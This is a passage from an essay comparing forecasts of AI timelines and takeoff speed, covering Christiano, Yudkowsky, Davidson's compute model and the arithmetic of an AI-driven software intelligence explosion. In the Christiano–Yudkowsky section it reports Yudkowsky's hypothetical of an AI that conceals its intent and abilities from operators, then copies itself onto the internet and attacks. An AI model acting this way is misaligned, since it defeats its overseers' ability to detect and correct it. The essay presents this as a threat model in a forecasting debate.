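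He divides this process into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users learn to work with the products, and finally whole organisations change to suit them. He expects the last stage to take decades and thinks it has barely begun, even in software engineering. He gives electricity as an example. Factory owners first tried replacing their steam engines with electric generators and changing nothing else, which did not work. It took 40 years to redesign factories to use electricity's ability to carry power wherever a machine needed it, and to change training, hiring and labour law to match.

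Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging made up only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, testing it, maintaining it and taking responsibility for it. If AI did the coding instantly, an engineer would still have two-thirds of the work left and could complete only 1.5 times as many projects. Reliability is another obstacle. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might always complete the same 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any task. A company could safely automate work only in the first case. His team found that accuracy had risen sharply in models released over about two years, while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

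He also cites translators, whose employment has stayed roughly stable although AI approached human quality almost a decade ago. Such cases show that automating one task does not necessarily eliminate a job. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if AI could do every part of the job, because translators would then have nothing left to specialise in.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss whether the outside world could slow the development of AI as well as its adoption. A self-driving car or a travel-booking agent has to learn from mistakes it makes in real conditions. Collecting that experience takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects. If this is a serious limit, slow adoption would also slow progress in the models.

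In the July 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework with one large exception. He said it holds "unless/until there's a discontinuity", which recursive self-improvement might cause. He took AI companies' plans to build recursive self-improvement seriously, but he treated it as separate from humanlike AI, economic transformation and superintelligence, and doubted that it would automatically lead to any of them. A company might claim recursive self-improvement because its AI had tested thousands of small adjustments to a model and kept the ones that worked, or because its AI had replaced the creativity of the world's AI researchers. In the near term, he expects recursive self-improvement to help mainly with qualities that a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency. His forecast of gradual change is still conditional, like that of Genewein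 and colleagues, because both allow that AI improving AI could upset it.

### When two gradual forecasts disagree

These positions are easier to tell apart by three questions than by the word "incremental": when AI will match human experts, how long superintelligence will take after that, and how long the economy will take to change. Few of the forecasts cover all three.

| | AI matches experts | Superintelligence | The economy changes |
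|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2025 | No date, but "something close to AGI" by 2025 | Perhaps by 2027 or 2028 | In the 2030s |
| Genewein and colleagues | No date, but AGI at median human level perhaps within a decade | Possibly within one or two decades | No date, but in a series of transformations |
| Progress is fading | Later than recent trends suggest, if at all | Later still | Little change soon |
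| Sceptics in Planned Obsolescence | Within about ten years, or already | Very long after AGI | Far in the future, if ever |
| AI as Normal Technology | No date, but humanlike AI is a very long way off | No date | Over a couple of decades |

Altman and Narayanan both expect gradual change, but they may disagree by ten to thirty years about when most of it will happen. Altman said in 2024 that AGI could arrive while the world mostly went on as before, and Narayanan said in 2026 that better models would not rapidly change the economy. Neither would be surprised if life in 2028 looked ordinary. But Altman expects a wildly different world in the 2030s, while Narayanan's "couple of decades" points to the mid-2040s. If offices took as long to adapt to AI as factories took to adapt to electricity, the process would take 40 years, until 2066.

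Altman and Narayanan also measure superintelligence against different people. Altman's test in 2025 was whether AI could make discoveries that humans could not make on their own. Narayanan compares AI working alone with people who use AI, and thinks it is possible to keep the people ahead. If an AI helped a chemist make an otherwise impossible discovery, Altman might count it as superintelligence and Narayanan as a powerful tool, even though they would agree on what it had done.

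People disagree more substantially about whether better AI would remove the obstacles to its own adoption. Narayanan argues that the next model release will not overcome unreliability, the difficulty of fitting AI into existing systems, unwritten professional knowledge, or regulation. But reliability depends partly on the models, and he hopes it will keep improving. More capable AI might also do much of its own installation, as in Davidson's example of a system that a company could adopt in a week. Clinical trials would be harder to speed up, because they can require thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. Better models could therefore shorten the delay a great deal in accounting or software but much less in medicine.

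## Why gradual progress might bring powerful AI sooner

Christiano's case for slow takeoff gives a reason to think that gradual progress would bring powerful AI sooner. If AI improves gradually, systems well short of AGI will already do valuable work, including some AI research. Powerful AI then arrives earlier, and perhaps AGI does too. Christiano's argument depends largely on how useful an almost-finished AGI would be, which he and Yudkowsky debated at length in 2021. Cotra, by contrast, has remarked that people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect later milestones, which suggests that short timelines and slow takeoff are in tension.

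### Christiano's two claims

Christiano's *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018) reduces the case for slow takeoff to two claims. The first is that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a better one, so it comes first. The second is that a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as big an impact as a better one. If both claims are true, AI will already have transformed the world by the time anyone builds AGI.

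Suppose that in 2036 a company could build AI as good as the best engineers. The claim about worse versions implies that in 2034 somebody could build AI as good as an average engineer, or AI as good as the best but needing frequent checking. The claim about impact implies that companies would buy that AI in enormous quantities, so the 2036 system would continue a boom that started two years earlier.

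Christiano thought this pattern had held up very well historically, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds the example of British economic output, which rises so smoothly that the Industrial Revolution is hard to find on the graph. But national output combines the effects of thousands of inventions, so it can rise smoothly even if some of them leap ahead suddenly.

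### Whether a worse version comes first

Responding to Christiano's essay in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky largely grants that worse versions of a technology come first, but thinks this is true in too weak a sense to matter. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical in Chicago, its builders had an almost critical reactor that produced very little power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

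He expects that people will always be able to look back after a sudden takeoff and find systems that foreshadowed it. A slightly worse AI might have existed for only a few hours, or for a year without producing a result exciting enough to persuade a company's board to spend $100 million on a larger version.

Christiano's short post argues against several possible causes of a sudden leap. If the leap comes from making a trained model bigger, he argues that somebody will have trained a worse model beforehand. If it comes from a single missing ingredient, he asks why AGI should depend on one. He concedes that he would be fairly persuaded by arguments anywhere near as strong as those for expecting a leap with nuclear weapons. Physicists could explain that leap in advance, because a chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out, but Christiano had not seen a comparable explanation for a leap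 in intelligence.

### Whether a slightly worse AI is almost as useful

Yudkowsky objects much more strongly to the claim about impact, which he calls "a massively invalid reasoning step". One of his reasons is that having most of an invention's ideas doesn't provide most of its ability. Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, added little to the standard AI techniques it relied on, yet it broke the trend in how well computers played Go. Yudkowsky also asks where to find the company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10% of Amazon's value, or the cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions.

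A small gain in ability can also have a large effect if it crosses a threshold. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was not good enough to replace other ways of finding them, but AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start doing so. Yudkowsky's more worrying example is an AI that wants to act against its operators. If it can hide 95% of what its actions mean, it does nothing suspicious and waits. Once it is sure it can hide everything, it attacks. Its ability to hide things may have grown smoothly, but the operators see no small attack before the large one.

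Yudkowsky's remaining reason is self-improvement. He sketches an AI that first helps with a dozen ordinary experiments inside a company. The company uses the next version to improve its own design, then gives the better AI ten times as many chips. The resulting AI realizes that it should hide its abilities, copies itself elsewhere on the internet and keeps improving there. Yudkowsky stresses that this is one possibility among many, meant only to show that an AI could have a precursor with 95% of its code but none with 95% of its impact.

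Christiano replies that weaker versions of each of these abilities will come first. Before AI is great at improving itself, it will be mediocre at it and will speed up research by a smaller amount. Similarly, he says that if AGI is much faster to deploy than earlier software, a somewhat worse AGI would take an intermediate time to deploy. This reply answers the point about self-improvement better than the point about concealment, because an AI that gains nothing from a partial attack has no reason to make one.

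### Chimpanzees and humans

Both men treat human evolution as the strongest case for a leap. Yudkowsky says chimpanzees have at least 95% of human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the human impact on the environment. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that neuron counts roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, which changed little, and roughly quadrupled again from chimpanzees to humans, which led to spaceships and nuclear bombs.

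Scott Alexander, who wrote that account, also scales evolution to the history of AI, a comparison he calls very forced. About seven million years separate chimpanzees from humans, out of the roughly 500 million since complex animals appeared. AI research was about 67 years old when he wrote, and the same fraction of 67 years is just under one year. If AI developed on this schedule, human-level AI would arrive only about a year after chimp-level AI, which probably could not double the economy.

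Christiano answers that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival as chimpanzees, not for doing science or building technology, so a simple change that would have made them far better at science could go unused for millions of years. AI companies want useful systems and will make such changes as soon as they find them. Alexander compares chimpanzees to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales jump from nothing to millions, but a company that cared about profit would never have gone so long without one.

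Yudkowsky replies that evolution still shows that some small changes in design bring very wide abilities, since natural selection needed to add only a fairly small number of genes to turn an ape into something that could learn nuclear physics. People building AI might find one of these changes before their narrower systems have had time to transform the economy. He accepts that modern AI is a partial exception, since it learns shallow patterns across an enormous range of subjects.

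Christiano's answer works well for easy improvements that people would otherwise overlook, but less well for improvements that nobody yet knows how to make, because people can want a useful system without knowing how to build one. Alexander was persuaded that the chimpanzee case should not count for much, and I can find no stronger conclusion in the exchange.

Christiano later suggested using AI companies' revenue to test the disagreement. He imagined a believer in fast takeoff who expects general AI systems to earn between $10 million and $10 trillion a year before takeoff, with each tenfold step in that range equally likely. Four of the six steps lie above $1 billion, his estimate for 2023, so the believer gives revenue a two-thirds chance of reaching that level before takeoff. Slow takeoff practically requires revenue to reach it, so when it does, the odds should shift towards slow takeoff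 by a factor of 3/2. At $100 billion, the total shift would be a factor of 3.

One critic argued that belief in fast takeoff implies nothing about how much money weaker AI will make. The critic said translation alone was a $60 billion industry, so everyone should have expected AI to earn a billion dollars. That answer is fair at $1 billion but gets harder to defend as revenue grows. Fast takeoff requires weaker AI to stop short of transforming the economy, so people who expect it would need to explain why revenue should stop growing just above the latest figure.

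### Slower takeoff, faster progress

Christiano's original essay has a section called "Slower takeoff means faster progress". This makes sense if two forecasters agree on when superintelligence will arrive and disagree only about the years before it. In the invented example below, both expect it in 2036.

| Year | Work AI could do on the gradual path | Work AI could do on the abrupt path |
|---|---|---|
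| 2028 | 10% | 2% |
| 2030 | 25% | 3% |
| 2032 | 50% | 4% |
| 2034 | 80% | 5% |
| 2035 | 100% | 100% |

The forecaster who expects a slow takeoff expects more powerful AI in every year before 2035 than the other forecaster does. In 2032, she expects AI that could do half of all cognitive work, while the other forecaster expects something close to what exists today. "Slow" describes how gradually AI capabilities rise, and a gradual rise has to start earlier to reach the same point by the same date.

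Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous. He argued that the date at which superintelligence becomes possible depends on how AI's abilities grow, which is what the two sides disagree about. In his picture, the slow curve starts rising slightly before the fast one peaks, and reaches its own peak later. If the abrupt path above led to superintelligence in 2030 and the gradual path still took until 2036, the forecaster who expected the abrupt path would expect more powerful AI from 2030 onwards.

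Both descriptions are correct for the curves they assume. Christiano's phrase can't show by itself that a slow takeoff brings superintelligence sooner, because it assumes that superintelligence arrives on the same date in both takeoffs.

### If AGI is equally hard to build

*Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* makes a stronger claim. It holds the difficulty of building AGI fixed, instead of the arrival date, and argues that AGI then arrives earlier if takeoff is gradual. Useful early systems speed up AI research. They also attract money, talent and chips, and free workers from other jobs to work on AI. If takeoff is sudden, weaker systems give none of this help, so people have to build AGI without it.

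Invented numbers can illustrate the argument. Suppose AGI requires 20 units of research, and people working without AI complete one unit a year. If AI doesn't help until the very end, AGI takes 20 years. If AI instead raises the pace to two units a year after four years, and to four units a year after eight, researchers complete 4 + 8 + 8 = 20 units in ten years.

Several commenters objected that holding the difficulty fixed is not enough. One proposed also holding fixed the date at which AI gets halfway to AGI. If getting halfway takes ten years without help from AI, a sudden leap might complete the second half almost immediately, and AGI would arrive in year ten. On a gradual path, the second half might take five more years, for a total of 15, and help from AI might cut that total to 12.5, so the gradual path would still be slower. Another commenter noted that extra money has no effect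 if AI research already has as much as it can use.

Stefan Schubert raised the simpler objection that if AGI arrived tomorrow through a sudden leap, no gradual takeoff could have got there as early. The reply was that the two scenarios differ in difficulty, because such a leap would require people to know almost everything needed to build AGI already, whereas a gradual path would mean there was more left to learn. The claim therefore holds only if AGI is equally difficult in the scenarios being compared, which limits its use because forecasters disagree about how difficult AGI is. Someone who thinks every small improvement is hard will expect a gradual, late takeoff, while someone who thinks AGI is easy may expect it soon and suddenly.

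### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson tried to quantify these effects in a 2023 model that extends *Biological Anchors*, Cotra's earlier model of when companies would be able to afford enough computing power to train human-level AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* reports Cotra's estimate as roughly 2050, later updated to about 2040. Cotra's model assumed that chips and algorithms would improve steadily, whereas Davidson's assumed that AI would speed up its own development.

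The model begins with a training requirement, the amount of computing needed to train AGI using the algorithms of 2020. Davidson's median is 10^36 operations (single steps of arithmetic), and he allows some chance that no amount would be enough. According to Open Philanthropy's summary of the report, his best guess is that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks would need one ten-thousandth as much, which is 10^32 operations.

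Better algorithms then make it possible to meet the requirement. In the model, effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, 10^35 operations can do what previously took 10^36. Davidson cites estimates that the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms had been doubling every 10 to 16 months.

Investment pays for larger training runs and for research into better chips and algorithms. When Davidson wrote, computing power per dollar had been doubling about every two and a half years, and the world was spending around $100 billion a year on chip research and $20 billion on AI software research. He thought 20% automation could be worth $10 trillion a year, far more than was being spent, so he expected spending to jump once investors could see the benefits.

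Finally, AI takes over part of the work. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on the model, shows how this feeds back into every earlier step. Better AI automates more tasks, which raises its economic value and attracts investment. It also speeds up chip research, which makes computing cheaper. Automating 20% of research tasks would let people finish 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as much, and Davidson conservatively guesses 1.3 times. If AI had automated 40% of AI research by then, he estimates a speed-up of about 1.8 times. In his simulations, this help shortens the time from 20% to 100% automation by a factor of about 2.5.

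A 10,000-fold increase in effective compute takes 5.7 years if it grows fivefold each year, and two years if it grows a hundredfold. Davidson thought growth after the 20% mark would probably be more than fivefold and could be a hundredfold. His median of three years corresponds to average growth of about 22-fold a year.

The 10,000-fold gap is a judgement, and Davidson gives reasons why it could be too large or too small. It could be too large because human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains. A model three times as large would need roughly ten times as much training compute, so if the chimpanzee-to-human leap in ability is any guide, AI could get from 20% to 100% with far less than a 10,000-fold increase in compute. The gap could be too small because machines often automate much of the work using simple methods that can't be extended to nearly all of it. Davidson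 suggests that people may have automated over 80% of the mental work done in 1700, when most people farmed, without getting close to a machine that could do all of it.

He gave the following probabilities in 2023, assuming that AGI arrives by 2100. In the middle column, the period begins and ends according to how much AI research AI could automate. The last column uses a much lower training requirement.

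| Time from 20% to 100% | All cognitive tasks | AI research tasks only | All tasks, if AGI needs about 10^31 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under one year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Under three years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Under ten years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

Davidson also put the probability of a takeoff of under three months across all tasks at about 10%, but called that number especially shaky. Takeoff looks slower when he counts only AI research because he expects AI to automate research before the rest of the economy. By the time AI could do a fifth of the world's cognitive work, it would already be doing more than a fifth of the work of improving AI.

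Davidson's model supports the argument from equal difficulty. With the training requirement held fixed, making takeoff two years shorter delays AGI by three years. For example, if AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks in 2030 and 100% in 2035, a takeoff two years shorter would run from 2035 to 2038. It would start five years later because there would be no useful early systems to speed up progress.

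But the last column shows a stronger effect in the opposite direction. If AGI is easier to build than Davidson thought, it comes sooner and takeoff is faster. The chance that takeoff lasts at least three years falls from 50% to 30%. A forecaster who moves their AGI forecast from 2045 to 2030 has usually concluded that AGI is easier to build, so they should also expect a shorter takeoff.

### The update from 2040 to 2030

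*Takeoff speeds update* later reran Davidson's model with newer data, after the release of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Another author wrote the update and thanks Davidson for extensive discussion. The update moved the model's estimate for full automation of the economy from around 2040 to about 2030.

Two changes produced most of the shift. Epoch AI's measurements suggested that effective compute was growing about twelvefold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the original, and this alone moved the forecast for full automation to late 2034. The author also estimated that models from late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson's curve implied that full automation would then need about 2 × 10^32 operations instead of 10^36, which alone moved the forecast to 2032. Together, the changes moved it to late 2028. The author gave an average of 2030 across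 a range of assumptions, with 2026 as the aggressive case and 2035 as the conservative one.

The update estimated that models at the time had an effective compute of 10^27, so full automation would need 200,000 times more. At twelvefold growth a year, that would take 4.9 years from the end of 2024, until late 2029, but help from AI brings the date forward.

The 2.5% figure is the weakest part. The author admits that it is hard to support with evidence and considers anything from 1% to 10% plausible. It also measures AI research, while the model's target is the whole economy. If AI research is easier to automate than most other work, as Davidson expects, AI's success at research makes full automation of the economy look nearer than it is.

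The updated model has both a shorter wait for AGI and a shorter takeoff than the original. Going from about 20% automation to full automation takes two to three years instead of four, and superintelligence follows within another year or two.

### Too little time for a four-year doubling

Kokotajlo pointed out a conflict between very short timelines and Christiano's test, under which output must double over four years before it first doubles in one. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, he argued, then on Christiano's view the economy should double in 2029, having already doubled over 2025 to 2028. Growth should therefore have started to rise by the time he was writing, but he saw no sign that it had.

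Someone who notices this conflict can give up either the short timeline or the slow takeoff. Kokotajlo said that Christiano and Cotra mostly responded by doubting that AGI would arrive within ten years, while he mostly doubted that takeoff would be slow. He recalled Christiano saying that if AGI did come within ten years, takeoff would probably be fast.

Every year of ordinary growth makes the conflict worse, because output must then grow faster in the years that remain. If the first one-year doubling starts in January 2031, output has to double over the four years from 2027 through 2030. Growth of 3% in both 2027 and 2028 multiplies output by 1.03 × 1.03 = 1.061. Output must then grow by a factor of 2/1.061 = 1.885 over the next two years, which requires average growth of 37% a year (√1.885 = 1.373). The table gives the same calculation for other dates, assuming that growth stays at 3% until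 the end of 2028.

| First one-year doubling starts | Four years in which output must double | Growth needed from 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2030 | 2026–2029 | 83% in 2029 |
| January 2031 | 2027–2030 | 37% a year for two years |
| January 2032 | 2028–2031 | 25% a year for three years |
| January 2033 | 2029–2032 | 19% a year for four years |

In the January 2031 case, world output rises by 89% in two years. Davidson estimates that AI able to do a fifth of all cognitive work would add about 10% to output if companies used it everywhere. For output to grow as fast as in the January 2031 case, AI would have to be far more capable than that by 2029, and companies would have to adopt it almost at once.

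*A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that if AI's contribution to output starts very small, it can multiply for years without anybody noticing it in the economic statistics. In a reply, a writer who is evidently Christiano says such a path can still pass the four-year test. He treats AI as a perfect substitute for people, so that total output is what people produce plus what AI produces, and assumes that AI output triples every year.

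The economy first doubles in a year when AI produces about as much as people do, because AI output then triples and total output goes from 1 + 1 = 2 to 1 + 3 = 4. Four years earlier, AI produced only 1/81 as much. If human output grows by 3% a year, total output grows by 6%, 11%, 24% and 53% over those four years and then doubles in the fifth. Output more than doubles over the four years, so the takeoff is slow by the main test. But it would fail the companion test, because output rises by only about 44% in the eight years before the first two-year doubling.

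At faster growth rates, the path fails even the main test. If AI output grew tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling of total output would begin when AI produced about an eighth as much as people, and total output would have risen by about a quarter in the preceding four years.

Christiano guessed in the reply that revenue from general AI was in the billions of dollars and growing two- to fourfold a year. He thought takeoff would very likely be slow if this revenue reached the tens of trillions before AI transformed the world. At threefold annual growth, a 10,000-fold increase from $3 billion to $30 trillion would take more than eight years. That fits his most likely date for transformative AI, the 2030s, much better than it fits a forecast of AGI by 2028.

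He also expected people and AI to produce more together than separately, which would let imperfect AI raise output earlier. He thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that AI's weakness at long tasks would by itself make people valuable enough as partners for takeoff to be clearly slow. A commenter disagreed, expecting the work left to people to slow the whole process so much that partial automation would add little.

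Christiano had raised his probability of a fast takeoff, by his own test, from 30% to between 40% and 50%. But he now put nearly all of that probability on paths close to the boundary between slow and fast. He gave less than 10% to a very abrupt leap of the kind Yudkowsky expects.

### Which kind of slow takeoff fits

Short timelines fit best with a slow takeoff in Davidson's sense, in which AI takes several years to go from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing all of it. The early systems that make this takeoff gradual also help bring AGI sooner. But the fit depends on why a forecaster expects AGI soon. Someone who expects it by 2031 because AI will speed up research has reason to expect useful systems for years beforehand, while someone who expects it because AGI needs only slightly more computing power than today's models has reason to expect a fast takeoff.

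Christiano's test is much harder to meet. AI companies may use their best systems for research before they sell them widely. This practice could bring AGI sooner while keeping AI's effects out of the growth figures. A short timeline passes his test most easily if AI's economic effects come late. Davidson guessed that if AI is safe to use, its actual use would rise from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95% in about ten years, which would leave plenty of time for a four-year doubling.

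None of this makes a slow transition from AGI to superintelligence more likely. In Christiano's and Davidson's arguments, the early systems speed up progress before AGI, and a world with enough AI labour to reach AGI early would also have a lot of it available just afterwards.

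## Whether AI doing AI research would end gradual progress

Companies could use the AI labour available after AGI to build better AI, which would then do more research and produce still better AI. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that this loop would cause an "intelligence explosion". For Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the key issue is the returns on cognitive reinvestment, which are how much intelligence a system gains by using its existing intelligence to improve itself. Each improvement arrives sooner than the last if returns are high, but the loop slows to a stop if they are low.

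Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate these returns. They consider a scenario in which AI can do every task in AI research but the stock of chips then stays fixed, so only software can improve. Software here includes model designs, training methods, data and the tools around a model. A feedback loop that runs entirely through software could be especially fast because it doesn't require building factories.

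The first effect would be a jump in the number of researchers. The chips that train a leading model can then run perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Eth and Davidson expected this to reach many millions within a few years. They estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and guessed that the extra researchers might cut this to a month or two. The jump could be smaller at first. If an AI needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million AIs would do only as much work as a few thousand experts. After the jump, the pace of progress would depend on whether the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

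### The arithmetic of the loop

Eth and Davidson measure this race with one number, r, which is how many times software doubles each time the total research effort ever put into the field doubles. They count software as having doubled when the same chips can do twice as much research, whether by running twice as many AIs or smarter ones.

If S is the level of software and H is cumulative effort, both starting at 1, this definition gives S = H^r. Once AI does all the research, the effort added at each moment is proportional to S, so with suitable units of time dH/dt = S. Differentiating the first equation gives dS/dt = r·H^(r−1)·S. Since H = S^(1/r), this becomes

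dS/dt = r·S^(2 − 1/r)

Dividing by S gives a growth rate of r·S^(1 − 1/r). As software improves, this rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is 1, and falls if r is below 1. Each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which matches Eth and Davidson's examples of 35% longer at r = 0.7 and 37% shorter at r = 3.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings if the first takes six months | Ten doublings if the first takes one month |
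|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 148 months | 25 months |
| 1 | The same | 60 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 38 months | 6 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 16 months | 3 months |

If r = 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months, the tenth takes about two months, so progress is almost three times as fast. But the whole 1,024-fold improvement still takes more than three years. This would be both an intelligence explosion and a slow takeoff. If AI takes over AI research and r is above 1, a slow takeoff with short timelines requires this combination.

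It also requires the first doubling to take about as long as doublings did when Eth and Davidson wrote. If automation cuts the first doubling to one month, as they assume in their example, ten doublings take about six months at r = 1.2 and about two years even at r = 0.8. So progress can still be fast at first even if each doubling takes longer than the last. The choice of ten doublings is also arbitrary, because nobody knows how many separate human-level AI from superintelligence.

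Taken literally, the formula gives infinitely good software in a finite time whenever r is above 1. At r = 1.2 with a first doubling of six months, this happens after 55 months. Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to pull r down before then, probably long before. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* identifies a further limit, the time one trip round the loop takes. Unless this time falls rapidly towards zero, growth can be faster than exponential but can't reach infinity in a finite time. Training a new model can take months. If no doubling could take less than a month, ten doublings at r = 3 would take at least ten months instead of three. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms could also make training runs progressively shorter.

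### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. Epoch AI did this for computer vision, measuring effort by the number of people who published papers in the field. Its median estimate was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its other central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing and similar systems learn from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. Eth and Davidson consider these four less relevant to the most advanced AI than the vision result.

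They also make a cruder estimate for algorithms in general. On large problems, the median type of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computing graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4. But nearly half of the types hardly improved, so r for an individual type can be near zero.

These figures leave out both improvements made to a model after its main training and entirely new abilities. Eth and Davidson think each omission might justify raising r by up to a factor of two, and their best guess is between 1 and 4. But these adjustments are judgements, and without them the vision data leave a real chance that r is below 1.

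r must eventually fall, since a fixed set of chips can do only so much. Eth and Davidson infer that the sooner AI takes over research, the more likely r is to still be above 1 when it does. Short timelines would therefore make an intelligence explosion more likely, which counts against combining them with a slow takeoff.

### Scarce computing power

All of these estimates come from periods when researchers had more computing power every year, so some of the progress that seems to come from extra researchers may have come from more and larger experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going into experiments and similar work. A million automated researchers with no extra chips might spend a lot of their time waiting for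 results.

Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its research budget efficiently, a 1% increase in one input raises research effort by 1% multiplied by that input's share of spending. Suppose thinking accounts for a third of spending and experiments for the rest. If thinking doubles but experiments stay fixed, research effort rises by only 26%, because 2^(1/3) = 1.26. With those shares, the loop would speed up only if r were above 3.

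Eth and Davidson's main reply is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If researchers learn to train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, the same chips can run far more experiments of that size. Doubling software efficiency would then double both inputs in the example above, and the loop would speed up at any r above 1. Automated researchers could also catch bugs before running an experiment, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and concentrate on methods that need little computing power, such as prompting.

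This reply depends on whether small experiments remain informative. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But Eth and Davidson concede that improving a GPT-12 might require experiments on something like a GPT-10, in which case experiments would need more computing power as the models improved.

Many algorithmic advances may also be useful only with large amounts of computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that past advances mostly helped large training runs, and illustrate the point with an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. As long as A is below T, better algorithms make AI more capable. Once A exceeds T, any better algorithms that AI discovers won't make it more capable until companies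 build more chips.

Companies would probably build more chips. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a loop in which AI's earnings pay for more chips. A chip that costs $2 an hour to run and does a professional's work might earn $20 or even $200 an hour, which could attract trillions of dollars of investment. But this loop needs factories, electricity and permission to build. Cunningham and colleagues expect such economic loops to be slower than the software loop, and note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If an intelligence explosion had to wait for new chips at every step, it would be much more likely to last for years.

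### Data and unwritten knowledge

AI also learns from data, and some of the data an automated researcher would need may not exist. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports this argument from Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance centre GovAI. AI research involves skills such as choosing promising experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computer clusters. People learn these skills largely through experience and may never write them down.

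Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera, narrating their work and answering an AI's questions. He suspects that companies would first need months of recordings, that the first attempt would fail, and that learning to use this new kind of data would take even longer. He thinks delays like these could add several years to takeoff.

Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, described a present-day version of the problem. To train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text, his company needs top specialists in attacking AI systems, who are in limited supply. He warned that making such environments too quickly will "just produce slop".

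Davidson replies that AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and he expects them to overcome shortages by buying more. He also expects automated researchers to find ways for AI to learn from much less data, which must be possible because people do it. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, whereas Waymo's self-driving cars needed many orders of magnitude more practice.

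The driving example shows that efficient learning is possible, though a teenager already has at least 16 years of experience of the physical world. It does not show how quickly AI would discover such a method. Reed doubts that it would be quick, because he thinks automated researchers will be weakest at inventing new approaches. Spending money to get data works better where experts can be hired to provide it than where someone has to run a factory for a year to produce it.

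### Tasks that resist automation

The arithmetic above starts when AI can do all of AI research. The first source of friction listed in *Lossy self-improvement* is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. The futurist Ramez Naam supports a similar view in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, published in September 2026, with data that OpenAI released about its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of the year, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average.

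On standard benchmarks, the same models look far more independent. Naam estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has an 80% horizon of about four hours, 16 times as long. He uses Epoch's rule for converting ECI points into METR time horizons, and acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ. Researchers may also have given the models messier work as the models improved, which would hide some progress. Still, to do AI research without people, AI would have to complete long sequences of tasks that take a person weeks or months. At Anthropic, Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of AI research tasks, but the company's chart showed none that it completed autonomously.

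People could make up for some of this by concentrating on whatever AI can't do. Eth and Davidson point out that if AI did 95% of research tasks, human researchers could all move to the remaining 5%, which would get 20 times as much human effort as before. Partial automation could therefore greatly speed up research, as it does in Davidson's 2023 model.

But Cunningham and colleagues warn that the speed-up might be temporary. Suppose training a model requires two steps that each use half of the computing power. If AI makes one step need almost no computing power but cannot improve the other, overall efficiency doubles and then stops rising. They call this a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a trained model run more efficiently, and less with new model designs. For the first few months, a growth spurt would look much like an intelligence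 explosion, because progress would accelerate in both.

### Ideas getting harder to find

In most fields, sustaining the same rate of progress takes more researchers over time. New Things Under the Sun's *Innovation (mostly) Gets Harder* reviews a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that chips improved by a steady 35% a year while the effective number of researchers grew nearly 20-fold from 1971. For corn and soybeans, research effort grew between sixfold and more than 20-fold, but yields improved no faster.

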